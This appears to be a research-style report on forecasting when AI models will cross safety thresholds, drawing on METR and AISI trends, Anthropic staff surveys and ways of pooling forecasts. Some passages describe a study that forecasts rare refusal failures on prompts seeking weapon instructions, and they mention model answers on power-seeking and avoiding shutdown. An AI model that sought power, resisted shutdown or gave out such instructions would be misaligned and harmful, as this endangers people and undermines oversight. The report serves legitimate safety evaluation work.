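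Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans always adds the same difficulty for a model. Using METR's 228 tasks, he found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that of o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore includes progress through the range where difficulty hardly increases, and may overstate how fast models will progress on longer tasks.

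### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has applied the same approach to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task.

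In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision cut the expected time for an eightfold increase, which takes three doublings, from 24 months to about 14. A company that had scheduled its cyber safeguards using the November estimate would have had about ten fewer months to prepare.

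AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. The February estimate had seemed fairly stable under a common check, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That check measures how much a fit depends on each past model, so it cannot show whether the next model will follow the trend.

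A shortage of long tasks also limits AISI's measurements. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The token limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. This is a serious drawback for judging safety thresholds, because a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

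Test results can differ between versions of the same named model. AISI found a later version of Mythos Preview stronger than the one it had reported on before. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small company networks. A forecast based on one data point per named model can miss this kind of improvement.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

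Companies also have to extrapolate from a small test to heavy use of the same model. Suppose each request has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. A test of 1,000 requests would catch the problem about 1% of the time, but 100,000 requests would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a method for this situation. The researchers gave each prompt an "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that a model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing that behaviour. The researchers then used the most effective prompts in a sample to estimate how much more effective the best prompt in a larger sample would be.

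If p is the elicitation probability at the top 1/n of prompts, the method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n. This means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the probability is one in a million at the top 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. −ln p has then shrunk by a third, and if it keeps shrinking at that rate, the probability will be about one in 460 at the top 0.01% and one in 60 at the top 0.001%. Developers can therefore spot a problem before the test produces any harmful answers.

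The researchers tried this on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some errors were large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Fewer underestimates are better for safety because an underestimate can lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

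Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though a model may behave differently when it acts in a real setting.

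The method assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, and the study did not examine this. It also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. The misuse tests mainly measured how often a model's refusals fail, which could help a company judge whether its safeguards are adequate. They are less suited to a threshold decision, because a model that never refused could still lack the knowledge to help anyone make a weapon.

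### From a test score to real danger

Even with an exact forecast of a model's scores, a company can't predict when the model will cross a safety threshold until it decides which score is dangerous. In the METR example, suppose that experts agree on 40 hours as their best guess but think the dangerous level could be four times lower or higher. If the dangerous level is 10 hours, Opus 4.6 had already crossed it in February 2026. If it is 160 hours, a model would cross it 490 days later, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. This uncertainty is larger than the gap between METR's fastest and slowest trends, and fitting the curve more carefully would not reduce it.

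Experts have reason to be unsure how far test results can be extrapolated, because test tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR had listed. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or pose severe risks.

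Data from inside companies partly support this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. An S-shaped curve through these two figures crosses 50% success at a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The agents also did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

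Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that the extrapolations are too high, although OpenAI and METR used different tasks and judged success differently. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks had been only 13% in March, so progress on real work was fast too. A company that dismissed the trend because of the gap could still be caught unprepared.

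METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result matters for thresholds for automated AI research, since a model might write code very well and still choose poor experiments. It matters much less for a cyber threshold, because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

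For cyberattacks, the main gap is between practice targets and defended ones. AISI's ranges had no active defences, and its tests gave the model initial access to the network. OpenAI's High threshold includes the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. AISI states that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how its results would carry over to defended systems. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should make the scores easier to interpret, but the new tests will have no long history of scores to extrapolate from.

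In biology, researchers can study the link to danger more directly by giving novices a model and observing what they can do. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. AISI checked the protocols' feasibility in a laboratory. This result is much closer to Anthropic's biological threshold than a score on written questions is, but the threshold also covers making and using the weapon. A company would still have to judge how many of the people who wrote feasible protocols could also complete those steps.

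## Asking staff what models will soon be able to do

When test scores don't clearly show whether a model has reached a threshold or soon will, a company has to rely partly on people's judgement. Anthropic called for informal forecasts in its 2025 policy. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, it has also described surveys in which employees judged whether a model could do a junior colleague's job.

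The surveys concern a threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached the lower of two such thresholds, called AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had acceptably reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Employees are well placed to judge this threshold because they do the work themselves, whereas few of them could judge from experience whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

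### Forecasts in words

Anthropic did not yet trust its informal forecasts for judgements about risk. Its policy called for these forecasts to give a "likelihood" but did not specify who should estimate it or whether it should be a number. When choosing which capabilities to prioritise, Anthropic also drew on input from "expert forecasters", domain experts, other companies and commissioned research.

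Some of the company's expectations appear in its system cards, but without probabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 warned that clearly ruling out the next biological weapons threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with existing methods. A security team can see from this that the threshold is getting harder to rule out, but "soon" could mean the next model or one a year away. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed out that only two months had passed since Opus 4.5. At that pace, a warning one model ahead gives a company about two months to prepare.

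In internal cybersecurity tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found "signs of capabilities we expected to appear further in the future". In its summary of this finding, Anthropic does not name the capabilities or say when it had expected them, so readers cannot tell how large the forecasting error was.

### The first surveys

Anthropic had four researchers assess Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes on its strengths and weaknesses, and estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic then asked them directly whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher, and all four thought it could not.

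Anthropic explained that a representative set of test tasks might cost more and work less well than observing the effects of AI on its own research. At this stage, though, the company could have reached its conclusion without the survey, because Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a suite of automated research tasks and Anthropic was confident that any model scoring below 0.6 had not reached the threshold.

The company also fixed in advance what survey result would count towards ruling out the threshold. It required that fewer than half of the participants believe the model could replace a junior researcher, and that the median estimate of the productivity gain be below threefold. Anthropic described the survey as new and expected to change these rules. It also considered participants' comments, which was sensible because the first rule was lenient. In a survey of 18 people, eight could have said the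 model could already replace a junior researcher, and the rule would still have been met.

In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Opus 4.5. It recruited them mainly from the 30 employees who used its programming tool, Claude Code, the most. They followed the same procedure and answered the same question, and none believed the model had crossed the threshold. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Participants consistently found that the model did excellent work on well-specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal.

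The survey now mattered more, because Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 on the research tasks, just above the 0.6 line beyond which Anthropic said closer scrutiny was needed. The choice between median and mean also began to matter. The median participant reported a doubling of productivity, which satisfied Anthropic's rule, but the mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times the original output, which would have exceeded a threefold limit.

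Both surveys asked participants what a model could do at the time and did not ask them to predict anything. The answers helped Anthropic decide whether a finished model had crossed the threshold.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer determine from its tests whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on the suite of research tasks and close to the maximum on most tasks in a second suite. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees, to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold.

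The new question included a short-term forecast. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company asked whether there was a greater than 50% probability that, within three months, staff could turn Opus 4.6 into "a drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher by improving its scaffolding and tools. This was a forecast about elicitation, or making better use of a finished model. It did not cover the capabilities of Anthropic's next model, which might also arrive within three months.

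Anthropic chose a broader group than before, including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, to make the sample more representative. Some participants reported experience with earlier versions of the model.

Anthropic stated in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Participants said it could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but found it lacked taste and revised its plans poorly when it received new information. Nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

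This unanimity depended on how much improvement in tools the respondents had in mind. In the system card, Anthropic reported that some of them thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher if it had sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. The company had some evidence for this view, because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one test. It conceded that models with highly effective scaffolding might plausibly be close to the threshold. The respondents' answer therefore depended on whether they expected anyone to build such tools within three months.

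In the first set of answers, five of the 16 people chose something other than the lowest probability on offer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed the follow-up in the system card and said it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". The summary in the Risk Report gave only the final result.

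An error in the survey would have had limited consequences in this case. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, one of the two safeguards that AI R&D-4 required. The other was a written case about models pursuing harmful goals, and Anthropic published a report on that risk even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. In a note on its policy page that month, the company explained that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and that it did not want to rely on them alone. An error would matter far more at a threshold that required safeguards the company had not yet built.

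### METR's objections

METR examined the survey in detail in two versions of a review, which it delivered to Anthropic in April 2026 and published in May. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

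METR considered the range of possible answers a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a 49% chance. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The answer also fit poorly with the company's requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, since few people would call a 40% chance of serious danger unlikely.

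Another significant objection was that employees may be bad at this kind of judgement. METR had run randomised experiments on how AI affects software developers' work, and the experience made it doubt that people give well-calibrated answers about such effects. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate how much better it might perform with the best elicitation. A finer scale or a larger sample would not correct a misjudgement that respondents share.

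METR also found that the wording might push employees towards ruling out the threshold, though it rated this as a minor issue. Anthropic had titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the start that their answers would be one of its main inputs on the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents who thought the model might soon have them had to contradict the wording to say so.

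METR raised a similar concern about the follow-up, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries. Anthropic rechecked the five answers that implied higher risk and apparently none of the other 11, so the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise, even if every conversation was neutral. Some of those 11 people might have misread the threshold as harder to meet than it was, just as others had taken it to be easier.

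One of the five people did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant error in the presentation of the evidence. It suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, so it dropped both points from the updated version of its review.

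METR also criticised the inference that Anthropic drew from the answers. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher might still speed up AI research dramatically. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. A survey about full replacement could miss this danger. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence from several fields.

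Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Some additional material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested a lower risk. But the evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't show that the survey was a good way to reach it. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

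Later in the spring, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This version took effect two days after METR delivered its reviews. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust did not request an external review of the August 2026 report.

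A company can sometimes avoid making a fresh judgement about how close a model is to a threshold by comparing it with a more capable model it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Staff can check such a comparison with ordinary tests if they are hard enough to separate the two models. The comparison helps only if the company has assessed the stronger model well.

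### How much 16 answers can show

Suppose Anthropic had chosen its respondents at random from all its technical staff, and a share p of that staff believed that the model met the threshold. The chance that a sample of n people contains nobody with this view is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with a result of zero:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

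For 16 people, p is about 17%. If more than 17% of the staff held the view, a random sample of 16 would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other surveys and for two less favourable ways of counting the answers about Opus 4.6.

| Survey | People asked | Answers counted as a possible yes | Share of all staff who might agree (95% upper bound) |
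|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, as Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, counting the missing answer as a yes | 16 | 1 | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, counting all five initial answers | 16 | 5 | 55% |

The first survey was consistent with more than half of the staff believing that Opus 4 could replace a junior researcher, though the model's low test scores make this unlikely. For Opus 4.6, the result depends far more on how five people's answers are treated than on the sample size. To bring the upper bound on the share of staff who would answer yes down to 5%, Anthropic would have needed 59 respondents, none of whom said yes.

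These bounds assume random samples, but Anthropic picked the 18 people mainly for their heavy use of Claude Code and the 16 partly for the variety of their jobs. Colleagues also talk to each other, see the same demonstrations and read the same internal test results, so 16 of them provide less information than 16 people who formed their views separately.

The calculation also measures only what employees believe. If a random sample of 1,000 employees all answered no, the company could be confident that almost all its staff thought the threshold was some way off, but they could still be wrong and a lone dissenter right, for example an engineer who had just built a much better scaffold that few colleagues had tried. A company that wants early warning should find out why someone disagrees before it averages or reclassifies their answer. Anthropic could have used its conversations with the five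 employees to do this, but the published account mostly explains why their answers did not count.

### Whom to ask

The people who use a model most have the best idea of what it can do, and have probably found ways of working with it that others have not. But they may also be enthusiasts or have jobs that suit the model, which could bias their answers. A broader sample reduces this bias but includes people with less experience. METR put the least trust in such people's guesses about the limits of elicitation. Anthropic has tried surveying both heavy users and a broader sample. A company could include both groups and report their answers separately, so readers could see whether the more experienced users are more or less worried than the others.

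Changing the sample from one model to the next makes it hard to follow a trend. Staff reported a median productivity gain of 100% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been no more useful, or it may have been more useful while the broader group surveyed gained less from any model. Anthropic noted that the newer estimates were more modest than those from surveys of its heaviest users. Asking some of the same people each time would help distinguish between the two explanations.

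Different parts of the question also need different expertise. An engineer who builds scaffolding can estimate how much a model will gain from better tools in three months. Someone who supervises junior researchers knows more about what their job involves, including the parts that written tasks leave out. In biology, Anthropic relies on outside specialists. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, tried Opus 4.6 on work relevant to biological weapons. They generally found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new insights.

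Employees may hesitate to give an answer that could delay their company's launch. Anthropic was able to message the five people whose answers stood out, so it knew who had answered what. An organiser outside the team responsible for the launch could collect the answers and ask follow-up questions without revealing respondents' names. This would reduce the pressure, though some employees would still want the launch to go ahead.

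Other companies also use expert judgement, for example in OpenAI's conclusion about Astra and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. To judge how much weight these opinions deserve, an outsider would need to know how many people were asked, what experience they had with the model, exactly what they were asked, and which answers changed, if any. METR obtained this kind of information from Anthropic.

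### Better questions

METR recommended that Anthropic offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a clearer account of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. To give earlier warning, it suggested that Anthropic report measures such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time or its spending on research. Most of these changes would take very little effort. Letting people enter any percentage is probably the most valuable change, because it would distinguish a staff that sees almost no danger from one that is nearly evenly divided.

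Two employees can give the same percentage but hold different beliefs. Suppose one thinks there is a 50% chance that colleagues will build the necessary tools within three months, and a 60% chance that the model could then do a junior researcher's job. The combined probability is 30%, which is "unlikely" on Anthropic's form. Another employee might be certain that the tools will arrive but see only a 30% chance that they would be enough. The difference matters for security because, if the first employee is right, someone who stole the model could build the tools without waiting for Anthropic. A better survey would ask separately how likely the tools are and how well the model would perform with them. It would also define "modest" by example, perhaps as what two engineers could build in a month.

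A survey could also ask about the next model, since the people who prepare safeguards need to know about it. They learn more if the survey asks for dates at several probabilities than if it asks whether an event is more likely than not. Suppose employees see a 10% chance that a model will cross the threshold by May and a 50% chance that one will by December. If the safeguards take six months to build and the company waits until December to start, they will not be ready until the following June. With the 10% date, the company would have known that it needed to decide much earlier whether to accept that risk.

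Finally, it must be possible to check whether the forecast was right. A forecast about a "drop-in replacement" can't be checked unless a company actually tries to fill a job with a model. The weaknesses that employees named in the Opus 4.6 survey suggest a more concrete question, such as how likely the model is, by a given date, to complete at least seven of ten listed week-long research projects to the standard expected of a new researcher. Supervisors would choose the projects beforehand and grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. This is an example, not a documented practice, and it would take much more work than a form because people would also have to do some of the projects.

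With a question like this, the company could also ask every respondent to explain the threshold in their own words before giving a probability, to check for misunderstandings. If it still needed to follow up, it could contact people who had given low answers as well as high ones, and publish both the original and the revised figures. The percentages would probably differ widely, and the company would need a rule for combining them.

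## Combining individual forecasts into one

Suppose a company asks five employees how likely its next model is to cross a capability threshold, and they answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The company will introduce its safeguards earlier than planned if the probability is at least 12.5%. This action level is illustrative, since a real one would depend on how bad it would be to act too early or too late. Three answers are below the level and two are above it, so the company needs a rule for combining (or "pooling") them into one probability. Four common pooling rules don't all lead to the same decision.

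| Pooling rule | Result | Bring safeguards forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4% | Yes |
| Average of log-odds | 13.1% | Yes, narrowly |
| Median | 10% | No |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 5.5% | No |

Nearly all the research on these rules comes from general forecasting, on subjects such as elections, loans and car sales.

### Mean, median and log-odds

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

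p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Averaging the probabilities is exactly right if the company believes that one of the five employees understands the situation and the company has no idea which one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar case, in which one expert gives 1%, another gives 10%, and the listener cannot tell whom to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

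A single high forecast can have a lot of influence on the mean. If the other four employees had all answered 1%, the one who said 60% would still have raised the mean to 12.8%, just above the action level. This influence is useful if that person has seen something the others missed, but it also lets anyone who habitually gives high numbers trigger a lot of work.

Forecasters have long found it hard to improve on the mean of individual forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1993 judgement that simple averages seem to work as well as "fancier combining methods", or better. It also cites later proofs that the mean is underconfident, meaning not extreme enough on average. One reason is that errors near 0% or 100% are lopsided. If the best estimate is 2%, an employee's forecast can be at most two points too low but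 far more than two points too high, so the errors pull the mean up.

The median is the middle forecast when they are listed in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. It avoids the lopsided errors because it depends only on how many forecasts fall above or below a value. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. If the highest rose from 60% to 99%, the median would still be 10%. In a small group, the median also depends heavily on one person's forecast. If the employee in the middle had said 13%, the company would have brought its safeguards forward.

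To average log-odds, the company first converts each probability into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and takes the natural logarithm. It then averages the results and converts back:

L = average of ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ))

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. Their average is −1.90, or 13.1%.

On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. The scale therefore suits rare events, where forecasts of 1% and 2% differ substantially. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) noted in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that averaging log-odds seemed to do slightly better than averaging probabilities in their forecasting project.

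The drawback of averaging log-odds is that answers near 0 or 100% can strongly affect the result. If the lowest answer had been 0.1% instead of 2%, the log-odds average would have dropped from 13.1% to 7.6%, while the mean would barely have changed. Few people can tell whether they believe 2% or 0.1%, yet here the lower answer would have kept the company from starting on safeguards early. An answer of 0% would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the others answered. A company can prevent this by restricting answers to between, say, 1% and 99%, but the limits it picks will also affect the result.

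### Pushing the result away from 50%

Extremizing moves a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues used the formula

t(p) = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 1.5, the average of −1.90 becomes −2.84, or 5.5%.

The argument for extremizing is that a group can know more than any of its members. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a probability of two-thirds that tomorrow's flip will be heads. If both saw the same flip, two-thirds is also the right answer for the group. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads and the right answer is three-quarters. The mean, the median and the log-odds average all give two-thirds in both cases. To get from two-thirds to three-quarters,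 the company would have to multiply the log-odds by about 1.6.

Baron and colleagues add that sensible forecasters give less extreme probabilities when they know they are missing information. Someone with strong but partial evidence may say 70% where the evidence alone would suggest 90%. This caution improves the individual's forecasts, but if each person in the group is allowing for different missing information, the pooled forecast is more cautious than it should be.

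Researchers estimated how much correction real forecasts needed using a tournament in which almost 2,000 people predicted international events. They looked for the correction factor, a, that gave the most accurate results on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For the half of forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best factor was 2.43 for the mean forecast and 1.78 for the median. For the less expert half, it was 3.08 for the mean and 2.34 for the median. The more expert half probably needed less correction because they thought they had more of the available information and so made less cautious forecasts.

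In the five-person example, the experts' factor for the mean would turn 21.4% into 4.1%, and their factor for the median would turn 10% into 2%, the same as the lowest individual answer. The tournament is weak evidence for using these factors at an AI company, because the researchers fitted them to the same questions they used to measure the improvement. The forecasters were also members of the public with varied sources, while employees of one company read many of the same internal documents.

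### When extremizing is wrong

Pushing a forecast away from 50% assumes that people with no special evidence would have started at 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that the right starting point is the probability everyone would give before seeing any evidence. They use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Pushing a 40% forecast of rain away from 50% would lower it. But 40% is well above 10%, so it reflects strong evidence of rain, and a more extreme forecast would be higher.

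The same reasoning can reverse the result for the five employees. Suppose they all started from 5%, perhaps because about one new model in 20 had crossed a threshold of this kind. Their log-odds average of 13.1% then means that the evidence has, on balance, raised their estimates. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 should raise the average further, to about 20%, whereas pushing it away from 50% lowered it to 5.5%.

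The general formula is

L = L₀ + a × (L̄ − L₀)

where L₀ is the starting log-odds and L̄ is the average of the employees' log-odds. The difference L̄ − L₀ is the average weight of their evidence. If they all have the same evidence, it should count once, so a = 1. If each has entirely separate evidence, Bayes' rule requires the company to add it up, so a equals the number of people. Separate here means that, once one knows whether the model will cross, one employee's evidence tells nothing about another's. The coin flips fell short of this, since both were evidence about the same bias, and the right factor was 1.6 instead of 2.

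| Starting probability | Same evidence (a = 1) | Some separate evidence (a = 1.5) | All evidence separate (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.1% | 5.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 20.3% | 91% |

Few models have crossed a capability threshold, so companies have no reliable base rate to start from, and nobody can measure how much of the employees' evidence overlaps. A company can therefore justify almost any pooled probability by choosing the starting point and factor that produce it.

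Colleagues probably share much of their information, and they may also share assumptions about how fast the next training run will improve the model. Google's internal betting markets provide some direct evidence of such overlap. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the bets of employees who sat within a few feet of one another. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast further from the starting point, and can even justify moving it closer.

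Shared evidence also distorts the ordinary averages. Suppose the employees who said 30% and 60% had both watched the same impressive demonstration. If the company counts their answers as one forecast and averages the log-odds of the resulting four, the pooled probability falls from 13.1% to 9%. If instead the three low answers all rest on one failed test, counting those three as one forecast raises the pooled probability to 24%. The company cannot tell from the numbers alone which correction to make, so it has to ask people what their forecasts are based on.

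An AI company has little basis for using any factor other than 1 without a record of the same group's past forecasts. Pushing the pooled probability away from 50% without that record would also be dangerous for an event that most staff consider unlikely, because it always lowers the probability and so makes the company less likely to start early.

### Weighting by past accuracy

A company can give more influence to people who have forecast well before. In the log-odds version, the formula is

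L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

where the weights add up to 1. If the employee who said 30% has the best record and gets twice the weight of each colleague, the pooled probability rises to 15.2%. If the employee who said 5% gets the double weight, it falls to 11.2%. The decision now depends on whose record is better.

There is good evidence that forecasting skill persists. In the company markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, traders with higher past returns also earned higher returns later. But those traders had made dozens or hundreds of bets, while an AI company may have only one or two models cross a threshold in a year. If the members of a group have each made only five forecasts, the best record among them may be due to luck.

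The company could build longer records of its forecasters' accuracy by asking staff to predict results it can check every few weeks, such as the next model's test scores. This would show who is generally overconfident, but it would be weaker evidence about who can judge whether a high score means a model has crossed a threshold.

Two simpler ways to weight forecasts don't require a long track record. Baron and colleagues got better results when they weighted forecasts by people's ratings of their own expertise and gave no weight to those with the lowest ratings. They also reduced each forecast's weight by 40% for every day since its last update. That rate would be too fast for most threshold questions, but a forecast made before a major test should count for less than one made after it.

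### Exchanging reasons before pooling

The log-odds average would be the same if all five employees had answered 13.1% instead of giving answers that ranged from 2% to 60%. But wide disagreement suggests that some employees know things that others don't, or that they understood the question differently, and the company can find out why they disagree before combining the forecasts.

Structured group methods combine forecasts in three steps. Each person first writes down a private estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates the estimates and reasons, often without names, and the group discusses them. Finally, everyone privately gives a revised estimate, and the facilitator pools these. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early decades of the Cold War.

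The private first round matters because people tend to adjust their forecasts toward those they have already heard, especially from someone senior. If the head of research opens a meeting with "about 5%", the company may never learn that an engineer was going to say 60%. Anonymity in the second step makes it easier to defend an unpopular number, though in a group of five the others can often guess whose it is.

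In the example, the employee who said 60% might explain that she has built a scaffold that doubled the current model's success rate on long tasks. The one who said 2% might realise that he had been thinking of a harder threshold. Suppose the revised estimates are 8%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. The mean is now 20.6%, the log-odds average 17.9% and the median 15%, all above the action level, so the choice between these rules no longer affects the decision. Extremizing the log-odds average away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would still give 9.2%, but there is less reason to do so now that the employees have shared much of their evidence.

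Forecasters may also agree after a discussion without having been persuaded. They may defer to a confident speaker, or give in because they are tired of disagreeing. The facilitator should keep the first estimates and ask anyone whose estimate changed a lot which argument persuaded them. If nobody can name one, the first estimates may be better than the revised ones.

Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to estimate their chance of being right if they had all the available information. A large gap between this estimate and their actual confidence shows that they think important evidence is missing. The researchers warn that these estimates would probably be less accurate than ordinary forecasts, because people have to guess at what they don't know. The question could still be useful to a company, because the missing evidence may come from a test it can run within a week.

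### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay, for example, one unit of play money if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of about 13%. Someone who believes the probability is 60% can expect to profit by buying, which raises the price. Traders decide how much to stake, so confident traders influence the price more, and over time so do those who have won.

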